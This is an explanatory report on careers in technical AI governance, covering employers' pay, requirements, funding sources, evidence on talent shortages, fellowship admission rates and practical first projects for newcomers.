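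RAND's AI centre has about 75 full-time staff, according to RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. GovAI had 40 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff on its website, as well as its leaders and policy staff.

| Employer | Produces | Staff | Technical requirement | Degree | Pay | Location and citizenship | Selection |
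|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Reports and briefings | About 75 | Understanding of AI systems and computing infrastructure | Bachelor's with 5 years' experience, or a higher degree with less | $110,900–183,300 | Five US cities or remote; clearance preferred | Cover letter, CV, writing sample |
| IAPS | Policy research and quick memos | Not stated | Fluency in AI safety, or proof of learning fast | None stated | $71,000–200,000 | Remote, most countries | Interview, references, perhaps a paid test |
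| GovAI | Research and training fellowships | 40 | Expertise in any relevant field | No strict rule | £80,000–100,000 | London preferred; sponsors visas | Paid work test, two interviews, references |
| MIRI | Policy research and briefings | Not stated | Strong AI safety background preferred | None | $120,000–200,000 | Berkeley preferred; some visas | Not stated |
| METR | Tests of AI models | More than 30 | Strong software engineering | None stated | $286,000–503,000 | Berkeley; visa likely | Usually some of: coding test, take-home work, interviews, two-day trial |
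| Amodo Design | Verification hardware | Not stated | Electronics, physics or similar preferred | None stated | £50,000–75,000 | Sheffield or London | Not stated |
| AI company (unnamed) | Memos for leaders and public analysis | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | $295,000–345,000 | San Francisco | Not stated |

### What the pay depends on

Pay depends more on whom the employer competes with for staff than on the subject of the work. METR competes with AI companies for engineers, and in *Careers* it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Its lowest advertised salary is well above the highest one AISI offered in the same month. The middle of METR's range is about $395,000, more than three times what GovAI typically pays in London.

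Pay for briefing jobs varies just as much. IAPS offers $141,000 to $180,000 for a policy director in Washington, while the unnamed AI company starts its analyst at $295,000. AI Safety Careers also listed a governance and policy fellowship at the nonprofit Transluce, at $200,000 to $300,000. MIRI's range for similar research tops out at $200,000.

80,000 Hours warns that policy organisations pay much less than frontier AI companies and that the gap widens with seniority. METR has mostly closed that gap for engineers, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits its recruitment because AI companies' pay has risen so fast.

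Of the seven employers, only RAND sets a firm degree requirement. Its *AI Security Resident* post requires at least a master's, though experience can replace a higher degree for most of its policy posts. Degrees can still matter at the other employers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions recent hires from top doctoral programmes, but also infrastructure contractors who moved into full-time jobs, which is a more realistic route for a good engineer without a doctorate.

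Foreign applicants have more choice outside government than in it. GovAI can sponsor British and American visas, and IAPS can employ people where they already live. METR says it can probably sponsor an H-1B visa exempt from the annual cap, so the applicant would avoid the lottery that most companies' candidates face.

### Requirements and preferences

These employers mainly look for engineers who build things, researchers who answer open-ended questions, analysts who quantify them, and translators who brief decision-makers. Most job adverts mix firm requirements with a long list of preferences, so good candidates may rule themselves out over a preference the employer would waive.

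In its advert for engineers, METR requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail. The engineer has to find faults in unfamiliar systems by reading logs, and spot mistakes in transcripts of a model's work. METR lists research judgement, writing, project management and experience with outside contacts only as "nice to haves". A weak writer can still pass the coding test, but the job includes explaining results to regulators and companies, so writing could decide between two finalists. Living near Berkeley is closer to a requirement, since technical staff work in the office there three to five days a week.

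Hardware engineers face fewer fixed requirements. Amodo Design's *Field Specialist* lists almost every skill as "highly desirable", including electronics, secure hardware and some exposure to AI safety. The firm values drive, cultural fit and a record of excellence above these skills. Someone who has built a working device and can explain its faults has good reason to apply, even if they have never heard of compute governance. Amodo also accepts general applications to its wider verification team, in which people need only express interest and explain what they would add.

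IAPS's frontier security post is typical of open-ended research jobs. IAPS wants someone who can start from a way that AI could cause a catastrophe and work back to a policy that would make it less likely. Applicants need no national security background, and knowledge of military procurement, cyber operations and crisis stability is valued but not required. They must write clearly and be able to run a project from choosing the question to delivering the result, and one finished paper can show both. IAPS also asked people to send the advert directly to strong candidates and not to post it publicly, which gave an advantage to people whose work its staff or their contacts already knew.

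RAND tested the same ability by requiring applicants for a 2025 post, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, to propose a project, say which policy decisions it might inform, and explain what they were most unsure of and how they would find out. A code sample was optional. GovAI may ask finalists for a research agenda covering their first two years.

For analysts, the best example is IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025), which covered chip smuggling, China's chip industry and data-centre security. IAPS wanted staff to "put numbers on our answers, even when we're uncertain". It expected at least one year of relevant experience for researchers and five for senior researchers, but it counted journalism and intelligence analysis, and would appoint an exceptional senior candidate with less than five. The written task was the main hurdle. Knowledge of chip design was preferred but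 not required, which makes sense because the ability to trace shell companies may be more useful for finding smuggled chips.

The requirements for translators are almost the reverse of METR's. RAND's *Research Lead*, a May 2026 advert with a salary of $146,200 to $261,400, requires at least six years of policy experience, strong relationships in cybersecurity or technology policy, and the ability to get a US security clearance. Engineering experience and work on AI models are only preferences. In practice, the clearance requirement limits the post to American citizens, and applicants can't build the relationships by taking a course. A machine learning engineer would usually have to spend several years in a more junior policy post first. The advert gives the contract length as both two years and three, so applicants may want to ask which is correct.

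### Who sets the question and who reads the answer

GovAI gives its research fellows the most freedom. They choose their projects and how to publish them, with guidance from a senior colleague. Their readers include officials in Britain, the EU and the United States, and AI companies writing their own safety frameworks. At IAPS, researchers run their own projects but have to drop them when an official needs a quick answer. RAND says it initiates much of its AI centre's research itself and funds it with donors' money, so the centre doesn't have to wait for a government client to commission a study. The centre's research lead takes the results to the White House, regulators and intelligence agencies.

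MIRI has already settled on its goal, which it sums up as the world needing to build an "Off Switch" for AI, and applicants have to be willing to work towards it. MIRI says the manager of its technical governance team reviews work before publication and keeps it consistent with the institute's wider aims. MIRI is open about this, and the job suits someone who already agrees. But a researcher who came to think an off switch was unnecessary would probably have to look for another job, and officials who read the team's work need to allow for that.

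Epoch AI takes almost the opposite approach. It makes no policy recommendations, as it explains in *Funders*. Its staff can estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, but they leave the regulator to decide where to set it. People who want to argue for a law would find this frustrating, but both sides of an argument can use the figures.

At METR, the timing of the work often depends on when a company plans to release a model. Staff also work under strict secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An engineer may therefore be unable to discuss some of their best work with most colleagues or show it to another employer.

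Amodo's engineers have to choose the problems they work on as well as solve them. In their first weeks, new staff list ways that AI development could go, choose a bad one, and identify a point where someone could intervene. They then turn the intervention into a claim that a device could check. From that claim they define an engineering problem, then write a specification and a plan for getting the device into use. The result may be a prototype, a white paper or a new company. The same engineer may have to convince readers at a funder, a client and a government.

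The contracts also differ in length. IAPS offered a one-year contract for its 2026 frontier security post, though it was open to negotiating a permanent one for an exceptional candidate. GovAI offers two years and RAND's policy residents get three, both with possible renewal. A year is barely long enough to plan, write and publish one substantial report, so a researcher on a one-year contract has to start looking for the next job while working on the first project.

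### Where the money comes from

Most of the nonprofit money comes from one grant-maker. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total for the funders with 2025 figures. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million. The figures cover all AI safety work, and many are informed guesses.

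By the same estimates, Coefficient's share could fall to about 56 per cent in 2026, even as its giving rises to $1 billion. But one of the main new funders is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and could provide about a seventh of the total. A nonprofit that wants to rely less on Coefficient may therefore have to consider funding that depends on the value of a company it studies.

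Epoch AI depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in large grants for which Epoch publishes amounts, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU's AI Office. It says it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes, discloses its sponsorships, and charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, arguing that this gives it more money in the futures where its work matters most. These investments also give an organisation known for neutral figures a financial interest in AI's growth, which makes the published sources behind those figures more important.

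IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, according to its *Governance*, and answers to the board of another think tank, Rethink Priorities. Refusing that money protects it from pressure by AI companies but not from dependence on a few philanthropists. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice its 2024 spending. It names Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters.

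These organizations share people as well as funders. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sits on GovAI's board. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, is an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security. These links help good ideas spread, but if a researcher falls out with one employer or funder, the next one may already know about it.

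METR has the strictest rule about money from AI companies. It accepts none, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from individual AI-company employees, within limits, but it now refuses any donation they make or direct. METR may give up large donations this way, because some of these employees are very rich and worried about AI. The harder case is a pooled fund that collects money from many people, including AI-company staff, and then decides for itself to support METR. METR already takes money from pooled funds.

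METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, while some METR staff hold confidential information from companies that the Office regulates. METR's restrictions on who can see this information therefore help keep it from the companies' regulator as well as from the press.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post, raises the worry that the staff of an AI company could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. The Next Web reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic did so in November. This creates a risk for employees, because if AI shares crashed, donors could cut grants just as AI companies stopped hiring. A researcher counting on one as a fallback for the other could lose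 both.

### Working inside an AI company

People inside a frontier company can see what outsiders have to infer. Anthropic's staff, for example, had the figures for the compute behind Claude while outside analysts were overestimating it. 80,000 Hours calls internal governance work critically important because it can affect which models a company releases and what it tells regulators. The unnamed company's analyst would link the technical and policy teams and write memos for its leaders, whom an outside researcher might wait months to meet.

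Employees can also act together, as they did in *Pacing the Frontier*. Officials might have paid less attention to the same request from a think tank.

The first argument against working on governance at an AI company is that the company controls the work. It can ignore an internal memo, keep it secret and dismiss the person who wrote it. It can also point to its governance team as evidence of good intentions and release the model anyway. Staff who own shares in the company lose money if their advice hurts the business, and a salary of $300,000 is hard to give up for one of $120,000. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

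People who leave AI companies can still influence them. METR developed an early version of the policies in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. GovAI's staff comment on companies' safety frameworks, and Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. They had to persuade companies or regulators, but the companies couldn't fire them.

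The best objection to Bengio's advice is that outside evaluators depend on insiders who will talk to them. The people who follow the advice will also tend to be the most cautious, which leaves decisions to colleagues who worry less. Mass resignations might still slow a company down, but a person deciding alone whether to resign can't count on others to follow.

The case for joining an AI company is strongest when the team has a formal say in whether a model is released, and applicants can ask for an example of a release that the team delayed or changed. The case is much weaker for a job that mainly involves writing public analysis. A think tank or Epoch AI would pay less for that work, but readers wouldn't have to wonder what the company had removed.

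## How scarce these people are and where they come from

According to 80,000 Hours, technical governance has "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them". MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 373 applicants to the MATS research training programme for summer 2026 chose technical governance as an interest, and 20 of them received an offer. So many people want to do the work, though qualified people may still be scarce.

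### Where the claim comes from

80,000 Hours interviewed experts for its review, but it doesn't list them or count the open posts or qualified candidates. Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued in 2024 that public institutions lack technical staff, but acknowledged that there was "little empirical evidence" on how well prepared governments are. Their main figure, from a 2017 source, is that fewer than 1 per cent of new American AI PhDs took government jobs.

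Most of the other evidence also comes from interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of published material on hiring, draws its least certain conclusions about governance. Its fullest source on governance was a small set of interviews from 2023, in which employers said they wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already know about AI. They did not list engineers. But these organisations probably attract engineers more easily than a ministry does, so the survey does not rule out a shortage of engineers in government.

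At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, only a few of them about governance. They reported that technically strong candidates often didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. On this account, governance employers can find people with technical skill but struggle to find ones who also understand government.

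Both 80,000 Hours and MATS have an incentive to think the field needs more people, so their evidence is more persuasive when it suggests that it doesn't.

### Four explanations

An employer that can't find an engineer may have any of four problems, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too few capable people | Posts stay empty even when the pay is good and anyone can apply |
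| Too few funded posts | Employers turn away capable applicants, and hiring rises and falls with budgets |
| Pay too low | Capable people exist but work elsewhere, and employers that pay more fill their posts |
| Rules on citizenship, clearance or procedure | Posts stay empty despite many applicants, and similar employers with looser rules fill theirs |

### Applicants per place

The MATS figures are the best available data on applicants, although they cover a fellowship and not permanent jobs.

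| Track | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a mentor | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 (5.4%) |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 (3.8%) |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 (2.2%) |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 (5.7%) |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap, and some of the 20 may have received offers in a different track.

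A low admission rate could mean that MATS had too few places or that too few applicants were good enough. Of the 25 technical governance applicants whom a mentor ranked, five (one in five) got no offer, compared with one in three among all ranked applicants. If places had been the only limit, more of the ranked technical governance applicants would probably have gone without an offer. But mentors may also stop ranking people once they have enough names.

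*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few left places unfilled.

A programme can have empty places even when suitable people applied, because selection is unreliable. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave those fellows. The applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS could make this comparison only for people it had admitted, which tends to weaken the measured relationship. Many of the people it rejected might have done as well as those it admitted.

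Admission rates also fall when more people apply, whatever their ability. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. But mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four recent cohorts.

Employers can reject nearly every applicant and still be short of senior people. Teichman's interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. If a think tank has five senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, it can take ten. If 300 apply, it rejects almost 97 per cent of them, even if 50 would have done the job well. Training more juniors would only raise that rate, and the think tank may still be looking for a sixth senior researcher.

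### How many posts there are

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security listings on 80,000 Hours' job board, from March 2023 to March 2026. The board's staff tag each listing with the main skills it calls for. Public institutions posted 386 of the jobs, including 215 from Britain's AISI.

| Employer | Listings | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
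|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 215 | 54% | 39% | 33% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 40% | 75% | 12% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% | Not stated |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | 39% |

Outside AISI, only 20 public-sector listings in three years called for software engineering, or about seven a year.

The true number of posts is higher. Employers fill some jobs without advertising them, and a research post may require an engineer even if it lacks the software tag. One listing can also cover many vacancies, as the EU AI Office's July call for about 40 contract staff did. 80,000 Hours cautions in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it lists only jobs relevant to the largest risks from AI, and that it sometimes misjudges which to include. But if open roles far outnumbered qualified people, many of those roles should have appeared on this board.

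Budgets also limit the number of posts, including the 40 at the AI Office. In the United States, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the federal government in 2025, about 14 per cent of those it had employed at the end of 2024. The figure comes from an analysis by the journal Science, quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. Probably few of them worked on AI, but with so many scientists leaving in one year, a lack of applicants is not the government's only staffing problem.

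### Where new doctorates go

In 2024, 1.96 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went into government, up from a low of 0.7 per cent in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 442 who went into industry made up 62.75 per cent of the total, so about 14 went into government. Across all computing doctorates from American universities in 2025, 44 of the 1,515 graduates with known outcomes, or 2.9 per cent, took government jobs, according to the Computing Research Association. Neither figure shows how many of these people work on rules for AI, and most technical governance jobs don't require a doctorate.

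Low pay can't be the only explanation. Universities also pay much less than AI companies, yet they hired almost 32 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2024. Stanford HAI also found that all of the growth in new AI PhDs since 2022 had gone into academia. Many researchers will evidently give up a lot of money for a job they want. A university typically lets them choose their questions and publish the answers, which CAISSI, for one, can no longer promise.

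Pay probably matters more for experienced engineers, as METR's difficulty keeping up with AI companies suggests. AISI has also grown faster than the AI Office, but this is weaker evidence because AISI's looser nationality rules may have helped as much as its higher pay.

### Rules that shrink the pool

Citizenship rules exclude many candidates regardless of ability. Among graduates whose residency was known in the Computing Research Association's survey, people who were not US residents earned 64 per cent of computer science doctorates and 70 per cent of computer engineering doctorates in 2025. Some of the remaining graduates may be permanent residents rather than citizens, so a citizens-only post could exclude even more. Governance jobs can narrow the pool further by requiring a security clearance, a policy or law degree, or a move to Washington or Brussels.

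The search for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser shows how procedure can lengthen a vacancy. The Commission first looked inside the EU institutions, found nobody suitable, and opened the search to outsiders in October 2024 (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*). Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an internal search was very unlikely to succeed and that a suitable scientist could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company.

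The Lead Scientific Advisor's basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). That is three times what the Office's experienced contract staff earn, though their figure is after tax. According to European Cloud's summary of the story, the post was still empty in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, and the Commission preferred a European. Abate was appointed in summer 2026. The post had funding and applicants throughout, which suggests that the delay was due to the rules, a lack of candidates at that level, or both.

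The US Tech Force is a larger test, although it recruits general technologists rather than AI policy specialists. The government aimed to hire 1,000 people for it by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). Candidates had to pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview. The first three lists sent to agencies contained 353, 201 and 163 names, according to The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*.

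By May, 10 people had started work, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), though more may have started since. Scott Kupor, who runs federal personnel policy, called government hiring a "heavyweight process" and said building a programme takes time. A lack of capable people can't explain the gap between roughly 700 approved candidates and 10 employees. Approved candidates aren't guaranteed a job, and agencies may also have lacked the money or the will to hire them. Federal hiring doesn't have to be this slow, since an earlier programme, the AI Talent Surge, hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

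It is therefore fair to call government "badly undersupplied" with technical people, but the phrase describes the labour market for them poorly. For junior staff, the main limits are the number of posts, the supervisors available and, in government, the rules. The case for a real shortage of capable people is much stronger at senior level, where employers need one person with technical judgement, policy experience and often a particular citizenship. AI companies make that shortage worse by competing on pay for many of the same people.

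### The scarcest specialties

Demand for information security is the best documented. AI companies asked for it in 49 per cent of the listings that Zurek examined, more often than software engineering or research. The shortage extends well beyond AI. The Linux Foundation's *State of Tech Talent Europe 2026* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of European employers are understaffed in cybersecurity, 14 percentage points above the rest of the world. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that very few programmes train people for AI security. A regulator that wants someone to investigate stolen model weights therefore has to compete with AI companies, banks and other employers.

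Evidence on chip design and hardware security is older and thinner. *AI governance and strategy*, an earlier forum post, described hardware knowledge as especially helpful for filling the gaps in compute governance. More recently, 32 per cent of MATS applicants interested in compute infrastructure advanced from the first screening to the mentors' review, compared with 46 per cent for technical governance. That may mean a smaller share had the right background, or only that the scoring suited other kinds of work better.

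The number of hardware graduates in the United States peaked around 2019–20 and then fell or stayed roughly flat, while the number of AI software graduates grew, according to Stanford HAI. Still, the ten American universities that produced the most AI-hardware doctorates awarded about 2,050 of them in 2024. The category is broad, and only some of these people could design a secure chip. But compute governance had perhaps 20 full-time specialists in 2023, so recruiting even 1 per cent of these graduates would have doubled that number. The difficulty is persuading them to turn down or leave jobs in the chip industry.

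Interviewees in several studies said that employers struggle to find people who can turn an unclear question into one they can answer. One example from the 2023 interviews was the question of how good AI training spread across many sites will become. An employer can't easily hand that to a contractor, because deciding what "good" means is part of the work. Teichman's interviewees called the same ability "research taste". The managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could own and lead work independently. This agreement is some evidence of a shortage, but each group was small, and almost any employer would like to hire people who need no supervision.

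### The backgrounds they come from

Published breakdowns of what technical governance staff studied are hard to find, so the best evidence is indirect. MATS applicants chose an average of 1.6 tracks each, and 76 per cent chose empirical research, which mostly means experiments on models. Technical governance therefore seems to draw heavily on the people who apply for AI safety research. 80,000 Hours considers computer science and machine learning the most directly relevant subjects, and also recommends physics, mathematics and electrical engineering.

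| Background | Typical work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and machine learning | Testing models, advising regulators | Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser |
| Electrical engineering | Chip rules, verification | Harper Gibbs, a fellow at ERA in summer 2026 |
| Physics | Sensors and verification equipment | Amodo's adverts list it as a preferred background |
| Security | Protecting weights, investigating break-ins | Officers the AI Office wants for such cases |
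| Statistics and economics | Trends, error rates, forecasts | Tom Kimpson, who works in a mathematics and statistics school |
| Policy and international relations | Treaties, advice to legislators | Christina Krawec, formerly of the IAEA |

The table shows that each route exists or that employers want it, but not how many people take it. TechCongress's 2025 cohort is one of the few groups that outsiders can count, but most of its members are computer scientists or electrical engineers, as expected in a programme that places technologists in Congress.

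Gibbs shows how early people can start. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), he is still an undergraduate at the University of Arizona, where he has worked in a hardware security lab on side channels, the physical signals that reveal what a chip is doing. At ERA he studied how to verify where AI servers keep a model's intermediate results. This resembles the work with power probes, and few policy graduates could do it.

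### What AI changes

AI now does much of the coding and analysis that employers used to give to junior staff. Employers who spoke to Teichman in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. The 2026 figures only partly fit that prediction. The Linux Foundation put AI's net effect on hiring for entry-level technical posts in Europe at −3 per cent, but its *Tech Talent Report Global 2026* (2026) found that AI's effect on technical hiring in IT overall was positive and grew from 26 per cent in 2025 to 31 per cent in 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to hiring at think tanks and regulators, because the foundation surveys ordinary employers and sells technical training.

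The 2026 tests at Epoch AI and METR, in which models fell short of what staff needed, are closer to governance work. Both tests required choosing a good question and recognising a bad answer, the abilities employers already found hardest to hire for. If AI makes the rest of the work cheaper, those abilities become more valuable, and the few senior people who have them will have more AI-written work to check.

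It is less clear whether demand for security specialists will rise or fall. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the value of new security training depends on how the work changes after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A model that finds security flaws could replace some of the people who look for them, but it could also create more work for those who fix the flaws or investigate attacks.

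AI also makes it harder for applicants to show what they can do. In its 2026 analysis, MATS found that scores on a coding test predicted whom it admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of them, and it recommended giving the test less weight. It also found that reviewers were in effect penalising applications that looked AI-written, though MATS had no clear policy on AI use.

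## Choosing a specialty and getting a first post

Since coding tests and polished applications reveal so little, a newcomer's best evidence is a finished piece of work and someone who will vouch for it. Getting both takes months, so the quicker steps should come first. These are ruling out posts that are legally closed to the newcomer, matching existing skills to one task, and trying that task for a few weeks. The next steps are to publish one piece on a real policy question, apply, and review the decision after a year. A newcomer who starts with a new degree can spend two years on it before trying the work.

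### Closed posts and the nearest task

Applicants can find out in an afternoon which posts are closed to them. For example, a chip engineer with an Indian passport who speaks only English and Hindi can't join the EU's AI Office, and most American government posts are closed to her too. She could still apply to AISI, METR or GovAI's London office, or work remotely for IAPS. If she hopes to get a British security clearance later, she should check how many years of residence it requires before she takes a job outside Britain.

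The best task to start with is usually one where the newcomer knows something that most people doing it don't.

| Background | Nearest task | Skill usually missing | Feasible first project | What a hiring manager would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or hardware engineer | Export rules, verification | How agencies write and enforce rules | Redesign a chip on paper to slip under a proposed limit | Whether customers would buy the redesigned chip |
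| Machine-learning engineer | Testing models | Statistics of small samples | Re-run a public evaluation with better tools and report how far the score moves | Whether someone else can repeat it |
| Statistician or economist | Estimating trends | How developers train models | Estimate one model's training compute in two ways | Whether every assumption is visible |
| Policy analyst with some coding | Advising legislators, writing standards | Enough technical depth to spot a false claim | Test one definition in a bill against ten real companies and reword it | Whether a company's lawyer could get round the new wording |

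The policy analyst's route is more common than it may look. Jacob Feldgoise took a policy degree, worked for the House of Representatives, and now analyses data on AI chip supply chains, according to his staff profile at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Engineers often have the harder gap to fill. The hiring managers John Teichman interviewed for MATS said that much knowledge of government is tacit, including political timing and how to build relationships across party lines. People learn it by working in government or alongside someone who has. Engineers can do this through a government placement fellowship or by finding a co-author with government experience. Two members of the team described in IAPS's *Compute Policy*, for example, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

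### Trying the work

80,000 Hours recommends trying jobs at several points between pure engineering and pure policy. A course is the cheapest way to start. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* is free and online, and takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program*, which ran from September to December 2026, covered chips, energy, national security, and federal and state proposals.

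The job consists largely of patient reading, so spending two or three weeks of evenings on the dull part is a better test of fit than a lively seminar. A hardware engineer could read the public comments on an export rule and list those that would change the rule. A machine-learning engineer could read a hundred transcripts of a model failing at a task and sort the failures by cause. Anyone who dreads the second week has learned, before leaving their current job, that the work may not suit them. Experienced hardware engineers can also advise people already working on governance, as 80,000 Hours suggests, while keeping their current jobs.

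### One project in detail

80,000 Hours thinks a single widely read analysis can establish someone as a credible voice, even without a long CV. Teichman's interviewees put much more weight on references from colleagues they trust than on policy projects people complete alone. Both views are plausible, because an article can get a stranger's attention but doesn't show how its author handles criticism. A newcomer should therefore find an experienced reader while the piece is still a draft.

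A good model is a December 2025 study by Amelia Michael, who then held a one-year research post at GovAI. American companies were planning data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and officials wanted to know why. Michael compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each country. The totals were similar, with cheaper energy in the United States and cheaper construction in the Emirates. So the companies probably had other reasons, such as subsidies or a wish to hedge against American delays.

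A newcomer could do one part of this in four weeks, starting by estimating how much the price of electricity matters. A 100-megawatt site at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour adds up to about $8.8 million a year, or $44 million over five years. The site would hold roughly 70,000 H100s, which would cost $2.1 billion at $30,000 each. The five-year difference is about 2 per cent of that, so cheap electricity alone is unlikely to decide where a company builds.

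Delay matters far more than that one-cent difference. If the company can rent out each chip for $2 an hour, a site that opens a year late loses about $1.2 billion in income, roughly 140 times what the one-cent difference is worth in a year. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, and its model leaves out how long a large site waits for a grid connection, because public data are scarce. A good follow-up would look for those waiting times, since they could reverse the conclusion.

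The project is good because an official could use the answer, a reader can change any figure, and its largest omission is easy to see. A poor version would have a title like "AI infrastructure in the Gulf", list a dozen considerations and recommend a balanced approach. Another would copy electricity prices from a brochure, leave out the chips and conclude that cheap energy explains everything. A hiring manager can tell the good version from the poor ones in a few minutes by changing one assumption and asking what happens to the answer.

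A newcomer also needs readers for the piece, and a public consultation is a good place to find them because officials have to go through the submissions. The newcomer can send the same piece to someone who has built a data centre and to someone likely to disagree with it. Either may later be willing to give a reference.

### Fellowships and courses

Research fellowships suit people who have done some work but have nobody in the field to vouch for them. Someone with years of relevant experience may do better to apply for jobs directly, especially in hardware or software engineering.

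| Programme | Length | Pay | Admission rate | Outcomes the programme reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 3 months | $21,000 in Washington; £12,000 on the 2026 London applied track | About 0.5% of applications in 2025 | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles a year later |
| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Not published; up to 45 places | Names of employers |
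| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200, with housing and meals | 5.4% for technical governance, summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 | About 3% | Names of employers |
| BlueDot course | 40 hours | Unpaid, but free | Not published | Names of employers |

Fellowships differ in their location and visa rules. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who can already work in the United States, but GovAI can sponsor temporary visas for London. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers no work visas but accepts remote fellows from many countries. MATS covers a J-1 exchange visa for fellows who need one.

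GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows (74, by its director's count), so anyone who applies only there needs another plan. The forms for Pivotal, a London programme, may take two hours for someone who applies to two or three mentors, which comes to about 67 hours per offer at a 3 per cent admission rate. At GovAI's rate, two-hour applications would take more than 400 hours per offer. Individual chances vary, but these figures suggest that a month spent on a good project is a better use of time than another dozen forms, provided the project noticeably improves the applicant's chances.

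MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compared summer 2026 applicants' scores with mentors' choices. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was paired with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher rating for research skills about 79 per cent of the time. For the writing test the figure was 53 per cent, barely better than chance, though only 82 people took it. The analysis didn't measure who later did good work. Still, an applicant with one evening to spare would probably do best to spend it describing past research clearly.

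Fellows can also choose whom they learn from. Mauricio Baker, who wrote the study of nuclear verification, supervises work on AI verification for IAPS and MATS. MATS's *Policy and Governance* also lists projects on data-centre inspections, export controls and auditing, and MATS expects each fellow to produce something concrete, such as a memo, a technical specification or a paper.

### What the outcome figures are worth

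The programmes reported all the outcomes in the table themselves, and they define them differently. GovAI counts longer-term jobs in AI governance, while the MATS figure covers all its tracks, and most MATS applicants want to do experiments on models. The difference between 60 and 75 per cent therefore doesn't show which programme is better. Satisfaction scores are even less informative. Pivotal reports 8.8 out of 10 for quality but warns that such scores are easy to game.

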